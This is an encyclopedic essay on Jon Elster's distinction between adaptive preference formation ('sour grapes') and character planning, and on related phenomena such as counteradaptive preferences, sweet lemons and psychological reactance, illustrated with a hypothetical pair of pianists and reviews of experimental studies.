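# Sour grapes and character planning: when adapting one's desires to one's options is autonomous

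## The fable of the fox and the question it raises about satisfying wants

Adaptive preference formation, commonly called "sour grapes", is a change in what a person wants that happens without their noticing, because some option is out of reach. In character planning, a person sees that a wish cannot come true and deliberately sets out to want other things instead. The Norwegian philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster drew this contrast in a chapter for Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), and again, slightly revised, in his own book *Sour Grapes* (1983). He held that desires formed in the first way are not autonomous, meaning roughly that they are not the person's own, while desires formed through character planning can be. Critics have disputed both the distinction and his reasons for it.

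The term "sour grapes" comes from a fable that goes back to Aesop. In Phaedrus's Latin verses, *De Vulpe et Uva*, a hungry fox leaps at grapes high on a vine, cannot reach them, and leaves, saying that they are not ripe yet and that he does not want to eat them sour. Phaedrus adds a moral aimed at people who disparage what they cannot do. Jean de La Fontaine retold the story in French in the seventeenth century, and his version opens Elster's chapter *Sour grapes* (reissued in 2016). La Fontaine's fox wants grapes that look ripe but calls them too green and fit only for louts, and the poem ends with the question of whether this was not better than complaining. Much of the later philosophical argument is about whether Phaedrus was right to mock the fox or La Fontaine was right to partly defend him.

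### The problem for utilitarians

In their introduction, Sen and Williams describe utilitarianism as judging a state of affairs by the sum of people's welfare, which they take to mean satisfaction or people getting what they prefer. It judges actions by the totals they lead to. Sen and Williams object that a person counts in this scheme only as the location of some amount of utility, much as a single petrol tank counts in the figures for national petrol consumption.

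Elster asked why the satisfaction of wants should be the standard of justice, or of choices on behalf of a whole society, if the wants may themselves come from what people have been able to get. Suppose someone must decide whether the fox may have the grapes. The fox thinks they are sour and doesn't want them, so a utilitarian can find no loss in keeping them from him. If anybody else has the slightest use for the grapes, the utilitarian should even prefer to keep the fox out. Yet the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he was already convinced that he would never eat them, so the utilitarian is relying on an opinion that the exclusion caused to show that the exclusion did no harm.

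In a preface to the 2016 edition of the book, the philosopher Richard Holton identifies two problems. First, if people's wants adapted without limit, every decision would end up satisfying them, so a theory on which we should satisfy wants would give no guidance. Second, satisfying an adapted want does not seem good enough. The fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he manages without them. Elster makes the second point in his chapter for Sen and Williams, where he says that nobody wants to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers in bulk, and that people who adapt their wants in this way are tranquillising themselves.

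Elster extends this problem beyond utilitarianism to any theory of justice that takes account of what people want. He includes John Rawls's theory, although it measures a person's share in "primary goods", such as income and liberties, which are useful to people whatever else they want. Elster points out that even Rawls has to consult preferences to rank two bundles of these goods when each contains more of something than the other.

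The fox is a slightly awkward example, as Holton admits. The grapes are not sour, so a fox who believes they are is mistaken about the grapes, and one could blame that mistake rather than his desires. In a cleaner case, the fox would know how the grapes taste and would simply have stopped wanting them. Brian Barry, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 1983, raised another possibility, that the fox said the grapes were sour without ever believing it.

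Elster's example of a missed promotion separates the possibilities more clearly. A man who tells himself that his superiors fear his ability is misreading the situation. If he comes to feel that the top job was never worth having, his preference has changed, though he may still see the facts correctly. Or he may rearrange his life to enjoy the leisure that a less prestigious job allows, which is character planning.

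### Terms

To have a *preference* is to want one thing more than another. Someone who would rather drink tea than coffee still has that preference in a house where there is only coffee. A person's *feasible set* contains the options she can obtain. For a diner, it is the dishes on the menu that she can afford, which may exclude the lobster. Economists let her preferences cover the whole menu, including the dishes she can't afford. The problem of sour grapes can't be stated without this convention, because it concerns how people rank things they cannot have.

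Most preferences are *first-order*, meaning that they are about things to have or do, such as a cigarette after dinner. A *higher-order preference*, or meta-preference, is a preference about which preferences to have. A smoker who wants the cigarette but wishes she did not want it has one of each, and they conflict.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy, in the broad sense, as governing oneself, which means acting on desires and considerations that belong to one's authentic self and do not simply come from outside. A student who studies law because she has thought about it and cares about it is autonomous in this sense, while a classmate who wants to be a lawyer only because his parents drilled the wish into him probably is not. The encyclopedia distinguishes autonomy from freedom, which concerns the ability to act.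 A prisoner who longs to go home is not free to do so, but the longing may be entirely his own. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire one's own. In one influential answer, quoted in Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), Gerald Dworkin defines autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones.

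*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash with each other or with one's behaviour. According to the psychologist Leon Festinger, people reduce this discomfort by changing an attitude, as when the owner of an unreliable car comes to think that reliability is overrated.

### Two musicians

Marta and Owen are pianists in their early twenties who have both wanted to play for a living since childhood. The state academy, the only school either of them can afford, closes its performance classes, so neither can become a professional pianist.

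Marta is miserable for some months. Then, without deciding to, she begins to find music shallow. Concerts bore her, and she feels a little sorry for the friends who still go. If someone asks her why, she complains about the empty display and the same forty pieces year after year. She does not mention the academy, and it has not occurred to her that it has anything to do with her opinion.

Owen is wretched too, and knows why. He does not want to spend his life wishing for this one thing. He has always liked history without caring much about it, so he decides to care about it and to teach it. He enrols on a course, sits in on the lessons of a teacher he admires, and stops reading concert reviews. It takes him two years, and there are evenings when he thinks it has not worked. In the end he does care about history, and he still thinks as highly of music as he ever did.

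Elster would say that Marta's preferences were changed by a *drive*, a non-conscious force that in this case relieves the tension of wanting what one cannot have. Owen wanted to have different wants and acted on that higher-order preference. The two also now regard music differently, which Elster thought typical. Adaptation usually makes people think less of what they cannot have, while character planning aims to make them think more of the options they still have. He offered this only as a tendency, and wrote that in general one can distinguish adaptation from character planning only by looking at how the want came about.

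Suppose the ministry considers reopening the classes and asks everyone who once hoped to apply whether they would still like a place. Marta and Owen both say no. An official who counts wants will treat their answers alike, but on Elster's view they should carry different weight. Owen's answer is a fair reason to spend the money on something else, while Marta's is little evidence of whether the closure was a loss to her, because the closure made her stop wanting a place.

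The closure led to Owen's answer too. If the academy had kept its classes, he would be at the piano. Both changes start from a belief about the limits of one's options, as Colburn observes of the two processes in general. Owen and Marta differ only in how they became content after the closure, so anyone who judges the two changes differently needs a principled reason why that difference matters.

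### Preferences as given

Elster's immediate target was utilitarianism, but underlying it was a theory of action that economists and many other social scientists shared. According to rational choice theory, people choose the option they rank highest from their feasible set, the options available to them. *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (Mongin, 1991) closely examines how Elster used this theory and where he departed from it. What Elster called the "thin" theory of rationality requires only consistency. A listener who prefers Bach to Brahms and Brahms to Liszt should prefer Bach to Liszt, and his actions should fit his preferences and beliefs. The thin theory does not address where his taste for Bach came from.

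There is also an assumption in the apparatus that is easy to miss. Speaking of preferences on one side and a feasible set on the other suggests, as Mongin notes, that the two are independent: a preference for one thing over another should not reverse merely because some third thing has become possible or impossible. Economists have a good reason for wanting this. When the price of coffee goes up and people buy less of it, an economist puts the change down to the price, and can do so only if the taste for coffee has stayed put in the meantime. If tastes moved whenever the options did, the explanation would fall apart. Marta is a case in which they moved. (Welfare economics, which ranks policies by people's preferences, runs into a version of the same trouble when the policies change the preferences.)

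Elster presented the book as the converse of an earlier one, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On the orthodox view, an action is a free choice within constraints imposed by necessity. Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast, chose his own constraint. With sour grapes, the constraint shapes the preferences behind the choice. Elster thought the two phenomena together called for a fundamental revision of the orthodox theory. In the preface, he also wrote that the earlier book now seemed to him too enthusiastic about people's power to choose their own character, and he warned of hubris in the idea that one can be master of one's soul.

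The 1982 chapter suited the collection it appeared in, since most of the contributors were critical of utilitarianism, though the editors also reprinted well-known defences by R. M. Hare and John Harsanyi. In *Human Welfare*, his review of the volume for the London Review of Books, Paul Seabright highlights one of the editors' charges, that utilitarians treat preferences as given and as known independently of anything utilitarian policy does. In their introduction, Sen and Williams mention people under a severely oppressive regime who lack the courage to desire freedom, and ask whether freedom is therefore worth nothing to them. They cite Elster for the general point that experience affects what a person desires.

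Elster wanted to replace the thin theory with a "broad" theory of rationality that would assess beliefs and desires by how they came about. Its standard would be stricter than consistency but weaker than truth and goodness. On this account, a belief is rational if the person grounds it in the available evidence, and the corresponding standard for desires is autonomy. Elster therefore concludes in the 1982 chapter that ethics needs history. Satisfaction that comes from resignation may feel exactly like satisfaction of an autonomous want, so measuring how content Marta is today will not settle what the ministry owes her.

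Elster, however, says in the chapter that he cannot define autonomy, and in the book he treats it as whatever is left after removing the desires that were formed in one of the bad ways. Colburn thinks this is circular, because one would need to know why adaptation is bad before putting it on the list, and it was supposed to be bad because it damages autonomy. Barry objected that most people acquire a taste for what they can get and lose it for what they cannot, and he did not see why they shouldn't. His example was that English people in 1850 cared more for knick-knacks and less for poaching than their forebears in 1750, which hardly looks like a failure of reason. Elster granted that every desire has causes, so he had to explain which causes make a desire non-autonomous, and why the cause of Marta's contempt for music is one of them.

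## Elster's conditions for adaptive preference formation

In his chapter for Sen and Williams, Elster compares adaptive preference formation with learning, manipulation, wishful thinking and other processes that resemble it, rather than starting with a definition. His comparisons give four conditions: (1) a person's preferences change, (2) they change because some option is out of her reach, (3) the process is not conscious, and (4) it relieves the tension of wanting what she cannot have. Marta, the pianist who came to find music shallow after the academy closed its performance classes, meets all four. Each condition is easier to understand from a version of her story in which it isn't met.

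### The four conditions

Suppose Marta scorns recitals at parties but lies awake at home thinking about the audition she never had. Her preferences have not changed and she is hiding her disappointment, as Barry suspected of the fox. To say that someone's preferences have changed, one has to know how she ranked the same things before and after, including things she could not get. Marta has such a ranking, because she knows roughly what a pianist's life is like. Mongin doubts that people always have one. When Elster asks whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the British, he compares how they ranked pre-industrial and industrial society before and after it. As Mongin objects, this assumes that the villagers of 1750 foresaw industrial society.

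Now suppose that Marta did lose interest in the month of the closure, but because a summer of playing in hotel bars had put her off the work. She wants only what she can have, but the closure didn't cause this. A match between people's wants and their options proves little on its own about whether the options shaped the wants. People can even limit their options because of what they want, as do the couples Elster mentions who marry to make it harder to leave each other on a whim.

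An option that is out of reach also differs from one that a person merely hasn't taken. If the academy had stayed open while Marta took an office job in another town and grew to prefer it, she would have adapted to her situation, but she could still have applied. Mongin complains that Elster is late to introduce this distinction between the state a person is in and the set of options open to her. Elster regards the distinction as merely conceptual. Living in the country, for instance, is a state that comes with its own options, namely all the kinds of farming a country person can take up.

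The third condition is that adaptation happens, in Elster's phrase, "behind my back". If Marta had understood why she was miserable and had set about changing what she wanted, she would have done what Owen did when he made himself care about history. There is a case in between, though. Marta might notice that the closure is turning her against music, watch this with some interest, and do nothing about it. She is aware of the process and still isn't planning anything. She probably counts as adapting, since she is not acting on any wish about what to want, and when Elster sums up his comparisons he says that adaptation differs from planning in being causal, without mentioning consciousness. (Colburn finds three different readings of this contrast in Elster's writings, and they do not always agree about a given case.)

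A person can be unaware of what moved her and still have good reasons. Elster makes this point about wishful thinking. A man who expects promotion because he longs for it may also have excellent evidence that he will get it, though he would have expected it without that evidence. Similarly, Marta's complaint that the concert repertoire is narrow may be fair even if the narrowness isn't what turned her against music.

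The last condition is that the change relieves her distress at wanting what she cannot have. Elster says that wanting a great many things one cannot possibly achieve is very hard to live with, and he names Festinger's reduction of cognitive dissonance as one mechanism by which people escape. Without this condition, adaptive preference formation would include a case in which Marta's lessons stop, her musical friends move away, and her interest lapses as an interest in stamps might, with no distress to relieve. Elster might not exclude this case, because elsewhere in the chapter he puts habituation and resignation together under adaptive preference change.

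The condition requires that the change be explained by the relief it brings to the people whose desires change. The ministry may be glad that nobody complains about the closure any more, and Steven Lukes, in a passage Elster quotes, suggests that the supreme exercise of power is to get people to have the desires one wants them to have. Elster replies, following the historian Paul Veyne, that rulers cannot produce such desires by deliberately trying to. Contented subjects are convenient for their rulers, but on Elster's account they are content because they would find the alternative intolerable.

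This explanation fits people who once wanted the option they can't have. It fits less well for a girl who grows up in the same town ten years after the closure and never thinks of becoming a pianist, because she has no frustrated wish to get rid of. Elster means his term to cover how preferences form as well as how they change, but his description of the drive starts from someone who already wants what she can't have.

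### A false belief or a changed desire

For Elster, adaptation changes how a person evaluates a situation, while wishful thinking changes how she perceives it. By this distinction the fox is a poor example of sour grapes, as Holton admitted, and Elster himself says that the fox in the French version is deluded about the fruit. Elster opens the chapter in his book with the economist Serge Kolm's remark that the fox's "too green" would be good Buddhism if he had reached it by exposing the illusion of desire, rather than through an illusion about the object.

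So Elster means the changed desire, but he is partly to blame for readers who think otherwise. He introduces the problem with a fox who thinks the grapes are sour, names the phenomenon after him, and only some pages later classifies the fox's mistake as one of perception. Other writers have repeated the ambiguity. The summary in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the fox, in one sentence, as telling himself that the grapes are sour and ceasing to desire them, as if these were the same thing. Colburn writes that the fox loses his preference for the grapes, but later discusses that preference as based on the fox's belief about how they taste.

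Retellings of the fable differ on this point, as Bovens (2021) shows in *Self-Management*. In an English version by Walter Crane and W. J. Linton, the fox declares that he has no taste for grapes, so his desire has changed. In the versions by Phaedrus and the eighteenth-century translator Samuel Croxall, the fox likes grapes as much as ever but has come to believe that these are unripe. La Fontaine's fox says that the grapes are fit for louts, and Bovens counts this as a third kind of change, a change of frame, in which the fox comes to see eating grapes differently. La Fontaine's line supports both Bovens and Elster, since the fox complains that the grapes are green in the first half and that they are fit for louts in the second.

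Bovens illustrates a change of frame with a smoker who has a sudden urge for a cigarette, finds the shop closed and remarks that smoking is bad for him anyway. He knew this all along. Marta's grumbling about the same forty pieces is similar. She is right that the repertoire is small, and she knew it at fifteen, but it did not bother her then. Since she has the facts right, Elster would presumably count this as a change in evaluation.

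In practice it can be hard to tell a change in evaluation from a change in belief. Bovens imagines a friend who flies from New York to Boston for work and pities people who take the train. Her company then makes her take the train, and she finds she likes it. She may have come to believe that flying is slower on average. More likely, Bovens thinks, she used to dwell on the trips when the plane was much faster and now dwells on the others. The second explanation is closer to a change of frame, but someone who dwells on the slow flights for long enough will probably get the average wrong too.

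The distinction matters for what one can do about the change. If the fox is only wrong about the grapes, tasting one will make him want the rest, but if he no longer cares for grapes, even a ripe one will make no difference. The distinction also matters for the utilitarian, and here Elster uses a finding from *The American Soldier*, Samuel Stouffer's study of the US Army in the Second World War. Soldiers were more frustrated over promotion in the services where their chances of it were good than in those where they were poor. The sociologist Robert Merton explained this by arguing that frequent promotion had raised excessive hopes. Elster suggests that soldiers may instead stop adapting their desires and begin to want promotion once it becomes frequent enough and is given on sufficiently general grounds.

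If Merton is right, the frustration rests on a false belief, and a utilitarian can arguably set it aside as irrational. But if the soldiers had stopped adapting their desires to their chances, they judged those chances correctly and wanted more than before. A theory that takes wants as given then provides no grounds for discounting their frustration.

### Overshooting and downgrading

Elster describes two symptoms of adaptation, one of which is that it tends to overshoot, leaving people with "excessive rather than proper meekness". The closure took only one career away from Marta, but she has also lost her taste for concerts, amateur chamber groups and the piano in her parents' front room, all of which are still open to her. Someone who plans can, at least in principle, fit his wants exactly to what is possible. Elster agrees with Leibniz that some restlessness is essential to happiness,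 so a planner might also decide to leave a few wants unsatisfied.

Elster suggests one source of the overshooting. Drawing on Tocqueville, Merton and Veyne, he supposes that in a society where few people rise, everyone else believes they have no chance of rising, when they actually have some. If their wants adapt to the chance they perceive, they will want less than they could have.

The other symptom is a tendency to downgrade what is out of reach, whereas character planning upgrades what is available. Elster pictures a man in a less than perfect marriage, who can either dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. Both reduce his frustration, but Elster holds that the second also leaves him more satisfied overall.

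Mongin points out that this is hard to express in ordinary utility theory, which has no absolute zero. Suppose Marta and Owen both started with a utility of 10 for playing the piano professionally and 5 for teaching history. Marta downgrades music, so her figures become 3 and 5. Owen upgrades history, so his become 10 and 12. Adding 7 to each of Marta's figures gives Owen's, and in the ordinary theory adding the same number to every figure doesn't change the preferences they represent, so Marta and Owen have the same preferences. Telling them apart requires a fixed point, such as a desk job that each of them rated at 4 before the closure and still does. Marta now ranks music below the desk job, while Owen ranks it well above. But nothing in the theory justifies the assumption that the desk job stayed at 4.

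The claim about overshooting could be checked, and Mongin regrets that Elster offers no test of it. Mixed cases would complicate one. A soldier might ask for a transfer to the front because he hopes combat will make him braver, and then become far more indifferent to danger and suffering than he intended. He planned the change, but it happened through adaptation, so Mongin thinks his case is not evidence either way.

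Colburn takes both symptoms to be typical of adaptation and thinks it uncharitable to read them as part of its definition. That seems right, since Elster hedges both with words like "tends" and "usually". Marta could still meet all four conditions if she had kept her admiration for music and developed, without knowing why, a passion for bookkeeping.

### Why such preferences are supposed to lack autonomy

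Elster argues partly by comparing adaptive preference formation with manipulation. Isaiah Berlin had observed that a ruler could condition people to lose the desires he had decided not to satisfy. Elster agrees that these people's remaining wants are not fully autonomous, and he says the same of a person's wants when her aspirations adjust without her awareness. In neither case does the person have a say in the change. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody manipulated Marta, and the drive spared her some pain. An objection to conditioning on the grounds that one person's will overrides another's would not apply to her case.

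Tore Sandven argues in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999) that people can adjust their desires to what they can achieve and still be autonomous and rational. He traces Elster's contrary view to a defective conception of human experience, which he also finds in rational choice theory generally. Elster could answer that he does not object to adjustment as such, since Owen adjusted his desires too. But then Elster needs to say what autonomy is, or at least what Owen has that Marta lacks.

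According to Colburn, Elster considers in the book both pointing to people who seem to control how their desires form and defining autonomous desires as those a person has deliberately chosen, acquired or modified. Elster is satisfied with neither, and falls back on treating autonomy as "a mere residual", left over once the bad mechanisms are excluded. He was more cautious in the Sen and Williams chapter, where he could list many mechanisms that produce non-autonomous wants but would not say with confidence that a want is autonomous just because none of them produced it.

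Elster offers some signs that a preference is not adaptive, rather than a definition of adaptive preference formation. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, is free not to do it, and knows all this, then necessity has not shaped her want, although some other disreputable process may have. If she wants to do many things she is not free to do, her wants in general probably don't adapt much to her options.

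Elster also proposes a formal condition, "quite tentatively". Let S₁ and S₂ be two feasible sets, and let P₁ and P₂ be the person's strict preferences under each. Then there should be no two options x and y, feasible or not, such that x P₁ y and y P₂ x. When a person's options change, a preference may become indifference, or indifference may become a preference, but no preference may reverse. For example, a fox who gives up on grapes should not start to prefer strawberries to raspberries if he previously preferred raspberries.

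Elster's main example is a man who, while free, ranks being a free civilian first, being a prisoner in a concentration camp second and being a guard there last. Once in the camp, he ranks being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last, so two of his preferences have reversed. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked being a guard below both, Elster would have seen in him "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

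Owen does badly on this test. He used to prefer playing the piano for a living to teaching history, but he would now turn down a place if the ministry reopened the classes. If he would refuse because he now prefers teaching, his preference has reversed and fails the condition, as Marta's does. He passes only if he is now indifferent between the two lives and would refuse for another reason, such as the two years he has already put in.

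Mongin finds a similar conflict in Elster's example of the Industrial Revolution. Elster supposes that people at first preferred pre-industrial life to industrial life, but later preferred industrial life and wanted an even better version of it that they could not have. He takes this unsatisfied want as a sign that they had stopped adapting and become more autonomous. But their original preference had reversed, which his formal condition does not allow.

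Colburn finds the definition of autonomy as a residue circular. Marta's contempt for music is not autonomous because adaptation produced it, and adaptation is on the list of bad mechanisms. But adaptation is on the list because the desires it produces are not autonomous. By the same reasoning, one could add any process to the list, including the childhood lessons that gave Marta her love of music.

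Elster could avoid this problem if he had an independent reason for putting adaptation on the list. He might appeal to clear cases, much as a judge can set aside a contract signed at gunpoint without first defining voluntary consent. Mongin is sympathetic to something like this. He thinks Elster's classification is roughly sufficient for the moral discussion, because ethics and law are largely about how concepts relate to one another, and applying them is a matter for casuistry and jurisprudence. Colburn allows that reflecting on clear cases might eventually yield a positive account of autonomy. But he thinks adaptation can serve as a clear case only if one already has some understanding of why it is bad, and some people do not find it bad at all.

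The problem about utilitarianism gives Elster a reason, independent of autonomy, to discount Marta's answer, since the ministry cannot cite a lack of interest that its own closure caused. But that reason applies to Owen's answer too, and Elster wants to discount only Marta's. The residual definition can't explain what is wrong with the way her preference changed. Colburn proposes that the real explanation of her preference would stop being the explanation if she knew about it.

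## Forbidden fruit and sweet lemons: the other ways in which desires respond to limits

Marta stopped liking music once she could no longer play it for a living. Other people want a thing more when they cannot have it, and limits also change how people feel about the options they still have. These cases differ in whether the person can get the thing and whether she comes to value it more or less.

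| | She comes to value it less | She comes to value it more |
|---|---|---|
| She cannot get it | *Sour grapes.* Marta finds music shallow after the academy closes its classes. | *Forbidden fruit.* A boy with no interest in a film longs to see it once his parents ban it. |
| She has it or can get it | *Tiring of what one has.* A man who wanted a sports car for ten years stops enjoying it a month after he buys it. | *Sweet lemons.* A graduate takes the only job in town, at an insurance office, and comes to find insurance fascinating. |

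A sweet lemon is something a person has, or is about to get, and values more because she is stuck with it. The graduate need not think less of the jobs she failed to get.

The table shows which way a valuation changed but not how the change came about, so Owen, who set out to care about history and succeeded, belongs in the same box as the insurance clerk. A person's choices alone don't show which box they belong in. Someone who now prefers history to the piano may value history more than before or the piano less, and as Mongin pointed out, telling these apart requires a fixed point of comparison. Psychologists usually avoid this problem by asking people to rate a thing on a scale and comparing their ratings with those of people who face no restriction.

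### Wanting whatever one hasn't got

Elster calls a forbidden-fruit desire a *counteradaptive preference*. His example, in the chapter for Sen and Williams, is a person who would rather live in London when he is in Paris, and in Paris when he is in London. As with sour grapes, his options shape his desires, but in the opposite direction.

Suppose Clara feels like this about town and country, rating the place where she lives at 4 and the other place at 7. From town, a move to the country looks like a gain of 3. Once she arrives, the country is worth 4 to her and the town 7, so she has gained nothing and wants to go back. If each move itself makes her 1 worse off, ten moves leave her 10 worse off than if she had stayed put, although each looked like a net gain of 2.

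Elster takes a more drastic case from the economist von Weizsäcker, in which a craving for novelty ruins a person through a series of apparent improvements. The version here multiplies Elster's figures by eight to express them as weeks. Clara can use a town flat for 4 weeks a year and a cottage for 12, and she accepts any exchange that gives her more time in whichever place she currently has for fewer weeks.

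| | Weeks in town | Weeks in the country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| After one exchange | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| After two | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| After three | 3 | 2 | 5 |

She agrees to each exchange gladly, and three of them cost her more than two thirds of her holidays.

Elster thinks nobody could choose to have preferences like these. He attributes them to a "perverse drive" that controls the person. His complaint is partly the one he makes about Marta, that a drive formed the desire and no higher-order preference helped shape it. Clara also fails his formal condition, because her ranking of town and country reverses whenever she moves. She does well by one of his informal signs of autonomy, which is wanting to do many things one is not free to do. But that sign can only show that a person's wants don't shrink to fit her options, and Clara's options still control her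 wants as thoroughly as Marta's options control hers.

Adaptive and counteradaptive preferences may not fail in autonomy for the same reason. Colburn notes that Elster finds most of the processes he compares with adaptation problematic, though not necessarily on the same grounds. Colburn proposes that Marta's preference isn't autonomous because it depends on her not knowing its cause. Some counteradaptive preferences are like that. Clara thinks she longs for the country because it is peaceful, and might stop if she realised that she longs for it only when she is in town. But the boy can say cheerfully that he wants to see the film because his parents told him not to, and go on wanting to see it. He knows the cause of his desire, so if it isn't autonomous, there must be another reason, perhaps that he wishes he didn't have it, though he may not wish that.

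Moreover, some people probably could choose such preferences. Elster concedes in a footnote that they may be useful in some larger sense, because a moving target gives people an incentive. A runner who always wants a time slightly faster than her best might be glad to have that desire.

Elster considers counteradaptive preferences less troublesome for ethics than adaptive ones, since losing them improves both autonomy and welfare. If Clara came to rate both places at 6 wherever she lived, she would be 2 better off and could stop paying to move. Someone who always rated her current home at 7 would be 1 worse off after the same change, even if it made her more autonomous. Utilitarians still have to explain whether forbidding a fruit harms a man who wants it only because it is forbidden, and whether allowing it would benefit him if he would then stop wanting it. Elster argues that a utilitarian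 who works only with rankings cannot answer these questions.

### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm's theory of forbidden fruit dates from 1966. He proposed that when someone threatens or removes a freedom that people believe they have, they enter a state he called *reactance*, which motivates them to get the freedom back. According to the account of the theory in *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), the person must know of the freedom and feel able to use it. She may then do what she was told not to do, turn on whoever is restricting her, or come to find the restricted thing more attractive. In an early experiment by Brehm and his colleagues, people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift.

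Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975), in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, tested a related effect with chocolate chip cookies. They told 146 women students that the study was about consumer preferences, and gave each student a jar of cookies. Some had two cookies throughout, and others had ten. For the rest, a second experimenter came in and swapped the jar for his own, so that ten cookies became two or two became ten. He said either that his subjects had eaten more or fewer cookies than he expected, or that there had been a mix-up. Each student then ate a cookie and rated how much she would like to eat more, from 1 (very much) to 9 (not at all).

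Answers, where lower numbers meant stronger desire, averaged about 4.2 when the cookies had been scarce all along and 5.6 when they had always been plentiful. Students wanted the cookies most, at about 2.6, when the supply had just shrunk because other people were eating so many. They wanted them least, at about 6.8, when the supply had grown from two to ten, which fits the category of losing interest in what one can easily have. Yet students in every group rated the cookies' taste about the same. This is therefore a fairly clear case of desire changing without a change of belief about the object, whereas the fable of the fox does not clearly separate the two. It is a less clear case of forbidden fruit, since the cookies were scarce but still available, and the students may have taken other people's demand as a sign that the cookies were worth having.

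Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, studied an actual ban on selling, owning or using laundry detergents that contained phosphates, which took effect on 1 January 1972 in the county that includes Miami. Seven to nine weeks later, interviewers asked 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa, which had no ban, to rate the phosphate detergent they had mostly used in the previous six months. The Miami women gave higher ratings than the Tampa women on all seven qualities, including stain removal (8.0 out of 11, against 7.0). They were also less supportive of laws against phosphates.

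Mazis recognised that the new detergents may have been worse, which would also explain this difference by making the old ones look good in comparison. He therefore put more weight on a contrast within Miami. One manufacturer had quickly brought out phosphate-free versions under its usual brand names, so its customers could keep their brand, while customers of slower firms had to switch. The women who had to switch rated their phosphate-free detergent lower, at 6.1 for stains against 7.4, and 71 per cent of them thought it cost more to use, compared with 30 per cent of the others. But the two groups rated the banned detergents almost identically.

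So the women who had lost more thought less of the product forced on them, which is the reverse of a sweet lemon, but they did not long for the forbidden one any more than the others did. Mazis suggests that ratings of the old detergents had little room to rise because people were already pleased with them. His results also concern beliefs about how well a powder cleans at least as much as desires. Elster would classify a mistaken belief of that kind with the idea that the grass is greener on the other side of the fence.

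### When people give in and when they resist

Sour grapes and forbidden fruit are opposite responses to the same event, so a theory that allows both explains little unless it predicts which will occur. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people come to accept a restriction if it is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent, but resist it if it might still fail.

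In their first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower city speed limits would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who read that the law was certain favoured lower limits more, and those who read that it was probable favoured them less, though the second difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both effects appeared in students who drove a lot but not in those who seldom drove.

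This experiment measured what people thought of the restriction, which is closer to sweet lemons than to sour grapes. To measure what people thought of the freedom they were losing, Laurin and her colleagues ran a second experiment, asking 258 Americans how important it was to them to use a phone while driving and how much it would bother them if they couldn't. Those who had read that a ban was definitely coming cared less about using a phone than people who hadn't read about a ban. Those who had read that the ban might fail cared more, even when its chance of failing was quite small.

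The experimenters told half the participants that the law was planned for India, to check whether people simply infer from a definite ban that phoning at the wheel must be a bad idea. If so, a definite ban in India should have put them off phoning too, but it did not. Participants changed their minds only when they stood to lose something, as one would expect if the change serves to relieve frustration.

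The second experiment is good evidence for most of what Elster describes. Participants were assigned to their groups at random, so the restriction caused the difference between the groups in how much they valued the restricted thing. The experiment doesn't show whether participants knew why they answered as they did. It also measured their answers minutes after they read about a ban that had not yet begun, whereas Marta's contempt for music took months to grow and has lasted.

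The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With* quotes Laurin's explanation that fighting a restriction is pointless if one can do nothing about it, but if one might beat it, wanting the thing more "makes sense" because it gives one a reason to fight. On this view, Elster's perverse drive has a use, much as his footnote allowed. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) connects the finding with Brehm's later work on motivation, which predicts that people exert themselves least when a thing is either very easy or impossible to get. Reactance should therefore be strongest between these extremes.

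The Miami ban seems to conflict with the rule about absoluteness, because it was already in force when the women gave their answers. But it was hardly absolute, since some households smuggled phosphate detergent in from neighbouring counties and others had stocked up in advance. Laurin and her colleagues add that what matters may be how final a restriction seems, and that people would not accept some abhorrent restrictions however final they were. Their example is the American government announcing that the state will arrange all marriages from now on.

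In later tests, reported in *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that people responded favourably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when somebody did but they had little mental capacity to spare. This suggests that people accept restrictions by default and have to think to resist them. It also fits Elster's idea that people adapt their desires without being aware of it.

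Sour grapes should therefore be most common where an option matters to people, they believe it has gone for good, and nobody is pointing out that somebody took it away. Marta's case fits this pattern. If the ministry had announced that the closure was under review, she would probably have wanted a place more than ever. An official surveying former applicants would then find strong demand for the classes during the review, but very little a year after a final decision. Anyone who judges the ministry by people's current wants will therefore judge it more favorably the more final it makes the closure.

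But giving up is not always sour grapes. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, people who repeatedly fail to win back a freedom may stop feeling reactance and feel defeated instead. A defeated fox stops jumping but may still want the grapes just as much.

### Whether sweet lemons are more innocent

Unlike Marta, who pities her friends who still go to concerts, the insurance clerk pities nobody. She is content without having had to disparage anything, and she can still see what was good about the jobs she missed. Elster's remark that upgrading leaves a person more satisfied also counts in her favour, though he made it in praise of character planning.

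How her enthusiasm arose is a separate matter. If it developed without her noticing, because she could not bear to be stuck in a job she disliked, it is as much an adaptive preference as Marta's contempt for music. Elster mentions couples who refuse to marry because they want to be sure their love is not adaptive. Learning that adaptation had only made them think better of each other would hardly reassure them.

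Sweet lemons can also keep people from improving their position. Elster describes Clara's opposite, a very conservative person who rejects any exchange that gives him less of whatever he has most of. If he starts where Clara finished, with 3 weeks in town and 2 in the country, he will refuse an offer of 2 in town and 6 in the country because he has grown attached to his 3 weeks in town. He would turn down each step back up the table and stay contentedly at 5 weeks in total when he could have had 16. Elster regards this conservatism as akin to adaptive preference change.

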